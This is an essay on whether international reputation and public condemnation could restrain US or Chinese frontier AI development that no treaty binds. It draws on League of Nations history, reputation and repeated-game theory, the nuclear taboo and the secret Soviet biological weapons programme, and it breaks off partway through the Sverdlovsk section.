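# Whether Public Opinion Can Restrain AI Development in Countries That No Agreement Can Bind

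## The claim, and what makes an agreement unenforceable

Governments that want to restrain a dangerous technology usually try to agree on limits. Treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons restrict what states may build, test or use. Since 2023, researchers and campaigners have called for comparable limits on frontier AI, the most capable general AI systems at a given time. Their main worry is superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual tasks. An agreement to limit AI is enforceable if the other parties can detect a violation and punish it severely enough that the violator would rather comply. Most frontier AI comes from companies in the United States and China, and no higher authority can make either country keep its word.

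### Three ways out of an agreement

An agreement does not bind a state that refuses to sign it. Suppose most governments agreed to cap the computation used to train a new model, and one government with plenty of chips and engineers stayed out. It would break no promise, so the others would have no legal complaint. In 2025 the United States looked more likely than China to stay out. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) notes that Vice President J.D. Vance told the Paris AI summit in February that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety. In July China's premier proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Dodge and Hochberg see this as an attempt to write the rules in Beijing's favour. Even on a more charitable reading, China's eagerness to sign an agreement is weak evidence that it would comply with one.

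A state may also sign an agreement and then secretly break it, as the Soviet Union did when it ran a biological weapons programme for years under a treaty that banned it. With AI, this could mean training a model on chips that inspectors don't know about, spread over several sites or rented through a foreign cloud company. US export controls on AI chips already face this problem. Dodge and Hochberg cite a February 2025 case in which Singapore charged three men with fraud over an alleged scheme to misstate where servers with restricted Nvidia chips would go. They also cite a Reuters review that found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking restricted chips through cloud services. An American violation might be even harder to detect, because a company or government agency could train a model for its own use and never release it, leaving outsiders no product to examine.

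An agreement may also be unenforceable because other states can do little about a violation even when they detect it. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by arming rebels in Nicaragua and mining the country's harbours. The United States rejected the ruling and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance. In 2016 an arbitral tribunal found no legal basis for China's claim to historic rights in the South China Sea, and China declared the ruling void. Other governments would be in much the same position if they proved that an American or Chinese laboratory had trained a model above an agreed limit. An air strike on a data centre in a nuclear-armed country would risk war, and sanctions on either economy would hurt whoever imposed them.

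The claim at issue is that public opinion could fill this gap. The court of public opinion is the judgment of a state's conduct by foreign governments, publics, scientists and the state's own citizens. It cannot compel a state, but it can cause reputational damage, meaning the state loses trust, status, trade or cooperation because others think worse of it. A norm is a shared expectation of how states should behave, whether or not anyone has written it into law. A few norms become taboos, which governments hardly consider breaking, whatever the gain. Critics mostly rely on naming and shaming, which means publicly identifying a violator to make it change its conduct. This can also produce backlash, in which the target defends the conduct or does more of it.

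How much public condemnation could help depends on how a state has escaped the agreement. Condemnation can reach a state that did not sign, and because it doesn't rely on military force, it can in principle reach the United States or China. But people can't condemn a training run they don't know about. Secret violations are as much a problem for public opinion as for a treaty, and perhaps a larger one, since a treaty can at least provide for inspectors.

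### Root, the League and Manchuria

The idea is more than a century old. Elihu Root, US Secretary of State and first president of the American Society of International Law, set it out in *The Sanction of International Law* (1908). He granted that international law has no police behind it, which would seem a fundamental difference to a lawyer used to domestic law. But he argued that police matter less within a country than lawyers suppose, because most people keep from crime for fear of their community's condemnation, and that nations were coming to live in a community too.

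*Rereading Root* (Slaughter, 2006) quotes Root's description of "a world-wide public opinion" that was already holding nations to common standards. Root thought governments would obey out of calculation rather than a wish to be liked, because a state that broke the rules faced "condemnation and isolation", while a state that kept them secured the protection of the law for itself. He also expected deference to this opinion to rise with a nation's "greatness and advance in civilization". The leading powers would therefore be the most responsive, which is the reverse of the worry that some states are too strong to punish.

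The argument has held up fairly well for how people behave within a country. Slaughter points to Thomas Tyler's *Why People Obey the Law*, which found that habit and respect for the law's legitimacy explain ordinary obedience far better than fear of punishment. Extending the argument to states is doubtful, because someone whose neighbours all shun him has few places to go, while a great power has allies, a home market and a domestic press that may take its side.

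War came six years after Root's address, and the Society was so dispirited that it held no annual meeting from 1918 to 1920. By then Root had revised his theory. In 1917 he argued that international law could last only among democracies, because only there does the public that makes the law also enforce it, and that the world could not stay "half democratic and half autocratic". If his revised theory was right, foreign criticism would have much less influence in Beijing than in Washington. But Slaughter's example of public opinion at work among democracies is mixed. In 2003 hostile publics sharply limited what other democratic governments could do to support the American invasion of Iraq, but the United States invaded anyway.

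The League of Nations, founded after the First World War to keep the peace, put Root's earlier theory into practice. US President Woodrow Wilson promised in 1918 a "definite tribunal of opinion to which all must submit". Lord Robert Cecil, who helped draft the League's Covenant, explained the mechanism to the House of Commons on 21 July 1919, during the debate on the *Treaty of Peace Bill*. Two states in a quarrel would have to submit it to a court or to the League's Council. Six months of investigation and three months of reflection would follow, and the facts would be published. A state could still go to war after that, but Cecil expected the pressure of opinion to make this very rare. "The great weapon we rely upon is public opinion," he told the House, adding that if the founders were wrong about it, the whole scheme was wrong.

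Cecil had two reservations that matter for AI. He expected the method to work only where the case was clear on one side or the other. He also called limiting armaments the most difficult problem of all, because he could not say how to measure what a country reasonably needed or how to make sure that it kept to a limit. Other countries can see an invasion, but they may not see a stock of weapons or an AI training run.

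Japan soon tested the scheme. In September 1931 officers of the Japanese army set off an explosion on a railway near Mukden, in Manchuria, and blamed it on the Chinese as a pretext for seizing the region. The League sent a commission under Lord Lytton, which published its report in October 1932. The Assembly adopted it in February 1933 by 42 votes to 1, with only Japan against. The Japanese delegation walked out, Tokyo gave notice the next month that it was leaving the League, and Japan held Manchuria until 1945. This was close to a fair trial of Cecil's prediction, because the violation was visible, the inquiry was public and the verdict was nearly unanimous. The Covenant allowed economic sanctions, but the members never applied them to Japan, so public opinion was the only pressure on it.

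Cecil was slow to give up the theory, but he amended it. In 1940 he maintained that Japan would have yielded over Manchuria if the other powers had acted as seriously as they did at Shanghai. Japanese forces attacked Shanghai in 1932, Western governments sent warships to protect their investments, and Japan withdrew its troops that year. The comparison offers some support for his claim, but it does not isolate the effect of the warships, because Japan also wanted Manchuria much more than Shanghai.

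The British historian E. H. Carr turned the failure into a general criticism in *The Twenty Years' Crisis* (1939). According to The National Interest's *E.H. Carr*, one of the fallacies he attacked was the League supporters' belief that public opinion would back international action against aggressors. Carr thought that power prevailed in the end if the powerful wanted it to. Times Higher Education's *The Canon* notes that he also asked for respect for justice and wanted states to behave as members of a society, though he doubted that they formed one. His own practical judgment was poor, and the book's first edition defended the appeasement of Germany. *EH Carr's The Twenty Years' Crisis*, a study of the book's influence, nevertheless credits it with profoundly altering the assumptions of the next generation of scholars, including Hans Morgenthau and Hedley Bull.

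### What people now propose for AI

Much the same dispute has returned over AI. Some people who want to slow AI put more faith in stigma than in law. They argue that AI development depends on researchers who want the respect of their friends and families, investors who avoid disreputable industries, and suppliers who fear for their reputations, and that an outraged public can drive all of them away. Laws would follow, codifying what most people already believed. Citizens who shared the belief would report violators, so no government would need to watch every computer. They cite as precedents the stigma against chemical weapons after the First World War and against human cloning in the 1990s.

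The stigma would have difficulty spreading far enough. AI is a very broad category, and disgust at one application need not carry over to the rest. The stigma would also have to spread between countries. If shame drove researchers out of laboratories in San Francisco but not in Hangzhou, Hangzhou would take the lead. Supporters of the idea largely accept this, and expect global rules to become feasible only once the stigma is global.

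The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, wants limits on AI development to be monitored and enforced. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty on its behalf in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used in a training run. It would forbid runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs alone. The upper limit is low enough to rule out a repeat of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The treaty would also prohibit research that leads toward superintelligence or makes cheating easier.

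Verification, or checking that a state does what it has promised, depends on the chips. They are expensive and specialised, frontier training needs thousands of them, and their supply chain is concentrated. Intelligence agencies and police would locate existing chips using purchase records, power consumption, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Monitors would then check what the chips were doing. For states that stayed outside the agreement, Scher and colleagues propose inducements such as security and access to AI infrastructure, then sanctions, and if necessary disrupting the offending project.

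The draft agreement would be hardest to enforce against the two countries leading it, the United States and China. Both would sit on the Executive Council, and each would rely heavily on its own intelligence to watch the other. If one openly broke the agreement, the other's main remedy would presumably be to leave it or to threaten force against a nuclear power. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

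Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI and Nate Soares made the case for a ban in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), and they address holdouts in an online supplement, *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* They think a government that understood the danger would want to sign, because building superintelligence would kill its own people and leaders along with everyone else. They suggest that people who expect defection are imagining leaders who see a 95 percent chance of wealth and power against a 5 percent chance of death. If a leader did see it that way, they want a coalition of great powers to make its readiness to use force unmistakable. They cite the limited American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent. But that was a superpower striking a much weaker state that had no nuclear weapons, so it is little guide to what anyone could do to China or the United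 States.

Other sceptics doubt that treaties restrain powerful states at all. Ukraine agreed in the Budapest Memorandum of 1994 to give up the nuclear warheads on its soil in return for assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022. That March, 141 members of the UN General Assembly voted to deplore the invasion, but Russia continued the war. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and still built a bomb.

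These cases only partly support the sceptics. North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 and held its first nuclear test in 2006, so the treaty may have delayed even a very determined government. Russia's critics also backed their words by sending Ukraine weapons on a large scale. The sceptics have a stronger case on AI itself. Uranium enrichment needs large and distinctive plants, whereas better algorithms keep reducing the computation that a given capability requires. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this trend and warn that advances in development methods could weaken their scheme.

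Dodge and Hochberg, a defence policy researcher and a physicist who has founded semiconductor companies, go further and argue that an AI treaty would do harm, because American courts and agencies would make American companies comply while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. China is behind in the most advanced models and in the hardware to run them, so it gains from any rule that slows the leader. They consider verification almost impossible, since the same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign with no change that an inspector could see. According to a footnote, Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, largely wrote the section containing this argument. Instead of a treaty, they want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, manufacturing tools, cloud access and talent, and they cite estimates that this leverage will last five to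 ten years.

Dodge and Hochberg's case has two weaknesses. They assert that Beijing intends to cheat, but their evidence is mainly its record on trade agreements and the conduct of other governments, namely Weimar and Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union. Their own remedy, an embargo, also depends on knowing where the chips go. If chips are too hard to track for a treaty, they are hard to track for an embargo as well, as the smuggling cases they describe show. Under MIRI's plan, China would at least help with the search. The asymmetry Dodge and Hochberg describe is still serious. If American researchers, voters and courts took a norm to heart and Chinese officials ignored it, the result would amount to a pause by one side.

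Most campaigners for a pause say they do not want a unilateral one. In the blogger Scott Alexander's satirical dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a supporter keeps proposing a mutual, monitored pause between the United States and China, and an opponent keeps replying that a unilateral pause would hand the future to China. Alexander points out that the activist group PauseAI asks for a treaty that China signs too. David Krueger, who spoke at a round of protests, described a sequence in which company leaders first agree to a conditional pause, then the United States and China do, and then the rest of the world. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

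The supporter in the dialogue admits that two real objections remain. China might decline the offer, or it might accept and secretly defect. In either case, someone would have to fall back on public opinion, and a campaign for a mutual pause leaves open what happens then.

Public opinion also has a role in these plans before any treaty exists. Yudkowsky and Soares need leaders to change their minds first, and Scher and colleagues are waiting for political will. Public concern could help to produce an enforceable agreement, as it has with other weapons. This is more modest than the claim that condemnation can restrain a state that no agreement binds.

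### Four questions for each case

In the history of arms and technology, states have often stopped doing something after critics condemned it, but few of these cases show that the criticism was the reason. Japan withdrew from Shanghai after international disapproval, for example, but there were also foreign warships in the river. Four questions help separate the effect of criticism from other influences.

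When a government gives up a weapon it hardly wanted, that is weak evidence of the force of public opinion. Such cases are a poor guide to AI, because many people expect superintelligence to bring decisive wealth and military power.

Enforcing an agreement depends partly on whether others can detect violations. Seismometers register nuclear explosions and satellites photograph missile silos, but other activities come to light only if an insider talks or the people responsible announce what they have done. Frontier AI falls between these cases because satellites can detect data centres but not the training runs inside them.

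Condemnation often comes with sanctions, a military deployment or the prospect of losing a trade deal. In those cases, the state may have yielded to the threat and cited norms to save face. The most useful cases for testing the effect of opinion alone are those in which the critics had no other leverage.

Foreign critics have an easier task when a state already has its own reasons to stop. Its programme may be expensive, obsolete, dangerous to the people who run it or already complete. Yudkowsky and Soares are counting on such a reason for AI, since leaders who believed that superintelligence would kill them would not need foreigners to shame them into stopping.

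## How a bad reputation could hold a state back

Criticism might restrain a government in two ways. It can lead other countries to trust the government less, trade with it less or treat it with less respect. It can also change what leaders and their advisers want, until they no longer consider the conduct an option. A government that thinks the conduct wrong should hold back even in secret, while one that fears only the consequences will go ahead if the prize is large enough or if it expects nobody to find out. But outsiders will find it much harder to change a government's mind than to impose consequences, and harder still to confirm that its mind has changed.

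### The cost of distrust

The legal scholar Andrew Guzman has developed the most detailed theory of what states lose by breaking international law. He assumes that governments are selfish and don't value international law for its own sake. According to Thompson's *The rational enforcement of international law* (2009), a review of Guzman's work, such governments still have three reasons to comply. They may fear that other states will stop keeping their side of the bargain (reciprocity), punish them (retaliation), or distrust them in later deals (reputation).

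Suppose the United States trained a model above an agreed limit. China might reciprocate by training a larger model of its own, or retaliate by cutting off exports that American industry needs. Brazil or Indonesia might do neither, but they could offer less and ask for more inspections the next time Washington proposed a deal.

Reputation matters most when retaliation would do too much damage to the state retaliating, as it usually would against a great power. Thompson describes the problem as a game between a violator, a state that might impose sanctions, and the rest of the world. The state imposing sanctions bears their cost, while every country that benefits from the rule shares the gain. If other countries object to the sanctions, the state imposing them also loses politically. Distrust avoids these losses because governments, in Guzman's theory, can "impose" it simply by revising their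 expectations of the violator, as Brewster explains in *The limits of reputation on compliance* (2009).

*Reputation and International Law* (Guzman, 2006) models how those expectations change. A state's reputation is what others believe about how much it would sacrifice to keep its word. They expect a state with a good reputation to comply if the sacrifice is no more than some amount X, and a state with a bad reputation to comply only up to a smaller amount, Y. If the sacrifice is between Y and X, others are surprised when the well-regarded state cheats and trust it less, but they learn nothing new when the badly regarded state does. Above X, they expect every state to cheat, so cheating harms no state's reputation. Easy compliance doesn't improve a reputation either, so Iceland would gain nothing by promising not to invade Lesotho.

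If governments assume that any great power would build superintelligence given the chance, a great power that builds it loses no trust. Campaigners who hope to shame a state out of building it would first have to create the expectation that responsible states hold back.

Guzman's theory is also about broken promises, and a state that never signed an agreement has not broken one. Brewster points out that a government can reliably meet its obligations and still look like a poor global citizen because it declines to take on new ones, as the United States did with the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. A state that stayed out of an AI agreement would lose some goodwill, but the theory does little to explain how much that loss would matter. Governments also want other kinds of reputation. Leaders may care more about looking tough than law-abiding, and foreign criticism can make defiance popular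 at home.

### When a violation pays

In the simplest case, a government considers a single violation that would gain it G whether or not anyone finds out. With probability p others do find out, and the government then loses L in trust, trade and status. If it weighs only these gains and losses, the risk of exposure deters it when p × L is greater than G. With a 0.9 chance of exposure and a loss of 8, the expected loss is 7.2, which deters a violation worth 5 but not one worth 10. Even certain exposure would not deter the violation worth 10, because the loss is only 8. If secrecy lowers the chance of exposure to 0.5, the expected loss falls to 4, and the violation worth 5 becomes attractive.

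Governments can also limit the damage to their reputation after a violation is exposed. Morse and Pratt (2019) describe how accused states first deny the charge or call the violation an accident, and then play down its seriousness or recommit to the rule. Their cases are Sweden and Israel, both accused of breaking the ban on torture. A government that trained a forbidden AI model could blame an engineer's miscalculation and promise to comply in future.

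Great powers deal with each other repeatedly, so a state that cheats may also lose its rival's future restraint. Game theorists study this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two states each choose between restraint and cheating in every round. Let T be the payoff from cheating alone, R the payoff to each from mutual restraint and P the payoff to each from mutual cheating, with T > R > P. A state that holds back while its rival cheats does worst. In a single round, each state does better by cheating, whatever the other does.

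Now suppose that each state holds back until the other cheats, and then cheats forever. Let w be the weight, between 0 and 1, that a government gives to the next round's payoff compared with this round's. The two options are then worth:

Restraint: R + wR + w²R + ... = R/(1 − w)

Cheating: T + wP + w²P + ... = T + wP/(1 − w)

Restraint is at least as good when R/(1 − w) ≥ T + wP/(1 − w). Multiplying both sides by (1 − w) gives R ≥ T − w(T − P), and so:

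w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With R = 3 and P = 1, a government facing a temptation of T = 5 needs a weight of at least 0.5. If T rises to 20, it needs a weight of about 0.89. If a round lasts a year, the higher weight means discounting the future by no more than about 12 percent annually.

Many governments are less patient than that. Brewster notes that states outlast the people who run them, and that a government two years from the end of its term has little reason to protect a reputation its successors will inherit. Foreigners may also forgive a new government for what the old one did, which makes the damage matter even less. A dictator may think further ahead if he feels secure, but may not if he faces a revolt. By this reasoning, a secure leadership in Beijing could care more about its long-run reputation than an American president would in a final term. Root's later theory, that international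 law could last only among democracies, suggested the opposite.

The more an agreement requires of states, the more their patience matters. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, modelled two countries that start with tariffs of 100 percent and value the next period's payoffs at 0.95 times the current period's. To sustain a tariff cut of 5 percent, each country must expect two periods of punishment if it cheats. Even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. They call an agreement "deep" if it requires states to act very differently from how they would have acted without it. A ban on superintelligence would be very deep for a country that thought it could win the race to build it.

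All of this assumes that a state that cheats remains vulnerable afterwards. A state with far better AI than its rivals might gain what Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, call a decisive strategic advantage, which would let it get its way in every sphere and keep that position indefinitely. Suppose it then receives a payoff W in every later round instead of P. If W is at least as large as R, cheating gives a higher payoff now and no lower payoff later, so even a perfectly patient government would cheat. Cheating can also be attractive when the state has only a small chance of gaining this advantage. If T and W are both 20, R is 3 and P is 1, a chance of about 11 percent makes the average later payoff from cheating equal to that from restraint.

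Finke (2026) makes a similar point about treaty design in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. If the signatories cannot switch off one another's AI development, a great power's main reason to comply is its reputation. That reputation is most valuable if countries with advanced AI still gain from trading with countries that lack it, which Finke considers uncertain. Patell and Guest think a dominant state might care less about how others treat it, but they doubt that a bad reputation would stop mattering entirely, because ruling as a tyrant may be less attractive than outgrowing rivals peacefully.

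The opposite case is a leader who believes that winning would be fatal. T is then smaller than R, so the required weight is negative and no penalty is needed. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) shows how a less extreme change of belief can also remove the temptation. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of cognitive work. The paper starts with payoffs that make racing to build AGI the better choice whatever the rival does, then revises them twice. The last column below applies the formula to the paper's numbers.

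| Belief about the race | Race alone (T) | Both hold back (R) | Both race (P) | Hold back alone | Weight required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advocates of racing are right | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Racing also risks catastrophe | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Winning may not bring dominance either | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The weights are illustrative, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to trust only the order of the payoffs. They make the last revision because dominance may require a very large lead, and because rivals could steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres. The leader might also lose control of its own systems.

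Even with the final payoffs, a state whose rival is racing gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back, so each side would still want assurance that the other would hold back. Racing would be pointless in every case only if leaders thought, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, that superintelligence would kill them no matter who built it.

### How far a bad reputation spreads

Downs and Jones (2002) argue in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law* that, contrary to a common assumption, a state caught cheating in one area does not lose trust in every area. They compare this to hiring a teenager you have known for years to build a website. If he turns out to be bad at programming, you will not let him teach it to your daughter, but you may still trust him to look after your house.

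In Downs and Jones's theory, a violation damages trust only in agreements that are exposed to similar pressures and that the violator values no more than the one it broke. A government that breaks a minor fishing treaty may still be a dependable military ally. In fields such as trade, reputation protects powerful states the most, because their partners value relationships with them highly and so are less likely to cheat them. Downs and Jones found almost no examples in the literature of a violation in one area ruining a state's reputation in all the others.

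Sanctions in an unrelated area work differently from a bad reputation. When the United States periodically threatened to oppose China's entry into the World Trade Organization over human rights, it was using trade as leverage. It did not expect China's human rights record to predict Chinese tariff policy.

Guzman replies that separate reputations can make each one stronger. If only conduct in trade affects a country's reputation in trade, every trade violation does more damage to that reputation. This defence is fair, but it helps with AI only if a state expects to want further AI agreements. Even then, other states may be unable to shut it out. Brewster observes that barring a country from climate agreements because it missed its emissions target would be worse for the climate than the original violation. For much the same reason, few governments would want to exclude the country with the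 most dangerous AI from safety talks.

A bad reputation may hurt a state more seriously by making it less secure. *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion*, a law review article, argues that lawbreaking can lead other states to identify the violator as a threat. They might then arm or form alliances against it. That could matter even to a state with no interest in future treaties, although the state would then be responding to these military and diplomatic moves as well as to criticism.

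Another objection is that states' record of keeping treaties is weak evidence that reputation works. States comply with most of their treaties, usually without much enforcement, but they choose which treaties to negotiate and tend to avoid those they expect to break. Downs and colleagues illustrate the problem with a story about a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the local orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, and counts about the same small number of mistakes in both. But the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier music. Similarly, a good record on undemanding treaties is little evidence that a state would keep a treaty to forgo a decisive weapon.

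The theory is also hard to test. Brewster complains that without an independent measure of the harm to a state's reputation, the theory can explain any outcome, because one can always say the harm was large if the state complied and small if it did not. That is a good reason to look at what officials knew and feared at the time, as well as what they did.

### When leaders stop wanting it

If leaders want advanced AI too much for concern about reputation to deter them, the remaining hope is that they will stop wanting it. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) describes three stages through which a norm might bring about such a change. In the first, campaigners ("norm entrepreneurs") try to persuade governments to adopt the norm, often through existing bodies such as the United Nations. Governments that adopt it at this stage mostly do so for domestic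 reasons. Once perhaps a third of all states have adopted it, the norm reaches a tipping point.

In the "cascade" that follows, other governments adopt the norm because of international pressure, even where no domestic movement demands it. They want to look legitimate and keep their peers' respect. In the final stage, internalisation, officials take the norm for granted and seldom discuss it.

Much of a norm cascade depends on reputation. A government that signs a declaration during a cascade may do so only because others have, and it may keep cheating in secret. Only a norm that the government had internalised would keep it from carrying out a hidden training run.

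The nuclear taboo is the usual example of an internalised norm. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald asked why the United States had not used nuclear weapons since 1945. Fear of retaliation is an incomplete answer, because for several years no other country had the bomb, and later the United States fought opponents who did not have it. Tannenwald looked at what American officials said to each other. In 1945 they had little moral debate about bombing Japan. In March 1953, during the Korean War, President Dwight Eisenhower and Secretary of State John Foster Dulles agreed that the taboo on atomic weapons would somehow have to be destroyed. They saw it as an obstacle created by other people's opinions. By the 1991 Gulf War, according to Tannenwald, officials largely shared the aversion themselves, and they ruled out using nuclear weapons against Iraq, which had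 none to retaliate with.

This is some of the best evidence that a norm can change what a great power is willing to consider. It isn't conclusive, since American commanders in 1991 could win without nuclear weapons and had practical reasons to avoid setting a precedent. The public may also be less committed to the norm than officials are. In a survey experiment published in 2017, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino found that a majority of Americans approved of a hypothetical nuclear strike on an Iranian city if it would save American troops.

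The taboo also applies only to using nuclear weapons. The nuclear powers built tens of thousands of warheads while the taboo grew stronger. A similar taboo might stop states from using AI in some particularly shocking way, but the campaigners who fear superintelligence want a norm against building it.

### Making restraint believable

A government that has sincerely decided to hold back still has to convince its rivals. Patell and Guest consider how the United States might do this. They use "restraint" to mean that the United States may build powerful AI but promises not to use it to threaten other countries' survival, which is narrower than a pause. If China believed the promise, it would have less reason to launch a preventive attack.

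One option Patell and Guest consider is for leaders to make a public promise, so that voters and foreign governments will blame them for breaking it. Patell and Guest doubt that this would be enough. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the voters gained from it, and foreign governments could do little to a state that had grown too powerful for them. A promise also does not bind the next president, and the current one may change once overwhelming power is available.

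Spending money to prove good intentions works poorly too. An aggressive government would spend just as readily, because it has even more to gain from avoiding an attack until it is ready to dominate. A better signal is a deposit that the government gets back only if it keeps its promise. The United States could, for instance, keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them, so a winner would still face some of the later punishment it might otherwise escape. But the deposit would have to be enormous to rival the gains from dominance, and a dominant state might take it back by force.

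The most complete reassurance would be AI systems that cannot, or will not, help attack other countries. Patell and Guest think nobody yet knows how to guarantee this. Rivals would also need proof that no undisclosed system existed, which brings back the problem of verification.

They are more hopeful about realistic conditions, in which a rival is unsure whether decisive dominance is possible, whether the United States will achieve it, and whether the United States would abuse it. Modest reassurance might then be enough to prevent a war. Stopping a race would probably take more reassurance, because starting to race is much less risky than starting a war.

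### Technologies that states gave up

Despite these difficulties, states and companies have chosen not to pursue many promising technologies. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected examples in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). States undertook or considered roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up "death dust", or radiological weapons. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but no one built it.

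Maas thinks people underestimate how often this happens, because they forget the weapons that states did not build. People may also assume in hindsight that an abandoned technology would never have worked. But concern about danger, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure seems to have been decisive in only a few of the examples. Conflicts of interest among officials ended work on French hovertrains, and cost as well as risk ended work on nuclear-powered aircraft. Maas adds that AI lacks several features that made restraint easier elsewhere, such as a long development period with nothing to sell.

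The research group AI Impacts set a stricter test, looking for technologies that someone had a strong incentive to pursue but gave up because of harm to others or ethical objections. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases that the group has investigated. Geoengineering, which would cool the planet by means such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. Some countries have forgone nuclear power worth $1 billion to $10 billion a year. The third case is challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Running them early in the COVID-19 pandemic might have saved $1 trillion to $10 trillion and between 100,000 and a million lives.

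AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* concludes that social norms can be a strong deterrent, especially when combined with enforceable regulation. A drug company that infected volunteers against the rules could have lost its standing in medicine and perhaps its business. Scientists have particular influence early on, and they can either discourage or encourage research. For years they avoided even studying geoengineering. Then the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, and within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold. Norms also vary by country. Nuclear plants, for example, are far more acceptable in France than in Italy.

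The main doubt about these cases is whether anyone was really tempted. A faster vaccine would have been worth trillions to the world, but Pfizer could have kept only a small part of that. AI Impacts cannot say whether the temptation in its cases was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion, and considers this the biggest reason to question the cases. We know roughly what society gave up, but not the decision-makers' G in the earlier arithmetic. AI companies expect to keep much more of the value they create, and a government that won a military advantage would keep all of it.

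To distinguish moral restraint from lack of interest, a historian would need records of officials who turned down a technology because of what others would think, even though they believed it would work, could afford it and wanted what it offered. Tannenwald found something close to this for the use of nuclear weapons. For most of the technologies on these lists, nobody has yet done the same archival work.

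## The secret Soviet biological weapons programme, 1972–1992

Few weapons have a worse reputation than biological ones. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans them, declares in its preamble that using them would be "repugnant to the conscience of mankind", but it provides for no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped to write the treaty, signed it, and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history for nearly two decades. The programme is therefore one of the best cases for studying how well a strong norm restrains states when nobody can check whether they obey it.

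### A ban without inspectors

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and keep only defensive research. Public criticism played some part. American use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam had angered other governments, and in 1968 thousands of sheep had died near an army test site in Utah. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, lobbied the White House for the decision. But the United States hardly wanted the weapons. Nixon's advisers thought germs were slow and unreliable in battle, and the country already had nuclear weapons and did not want to show poorer countries how to make a cheap substitute.

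The convention followed in April 1972 and took effect in 1975. Article I forbids states ever to "develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" germs or toxins that have no peaceful justification. Research on vaccines remains legal, although it uses many of the same microbes and much of the same equipment. The Soviet government opposed inspections on its territory, and Western governments did not insist on them because they considered biological weapons nearly useless. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any action against itself, as the United States still can.

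Soviet leaders then expanded their programme. In the early 1970s they created Biopreparat, nominally a civilian organisation for vaccines and medicines, to do much of the weapons work under cover. Biopreparat and the Defence Ministry's laboratories eventually employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites. They worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases, and built the capacity to produce some agents in very large quantities.

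One reason seems to be that Soviet officials did not believe Nixon. Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's deputy head, later wrote that he and his colleagues assumed the American programme had continued in secret. The historian Raymond Garthoff has argued that the United States may have encouraged this belief, because the FBI used double agents to feed Moscow false reports of continuing work. American restraint was public and largely sincere, but it failed to reassure the country's main rival.

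### The outbreak at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 people in the south of Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million, began to die of anthrax. The authorities could not hide the epidemic from residents, so they falsely blamed uninspected meat and warned against it in posters and newspapers. Fire brigades washed buildings and trees, police shot stray dogs, and clinics vaccinated most of the 59,000 people they considered eligible. According to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*, the Soviet military did not tell even local health authorities what they were dealing with, which may have led to more deaths.

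News of the epidemic reached the Western press early in 1980. American officials charged that anthrax had escaped from a military laboratory in the city. Soviet journals published articles blaming infected livestock, and Soviet officials kept to that explanation for about ten years, according to The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*. The cover story was plausible because anthrax had been present among the region's animals since before the 1917 revolution.

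Some Western scientists found the Soviet account credible. Meselson pressed for an independent investigation, and in 1988 two Soviet physicians came to the United States to present their evidence. They described 96 cases, of which 79 were intestinal and 17 affected the skin. All 64 deaths they reported were among the intestinal cases. Meselson and three other scientists who heard them thought the account plausible but wanted more evidence from patients and autopsies.

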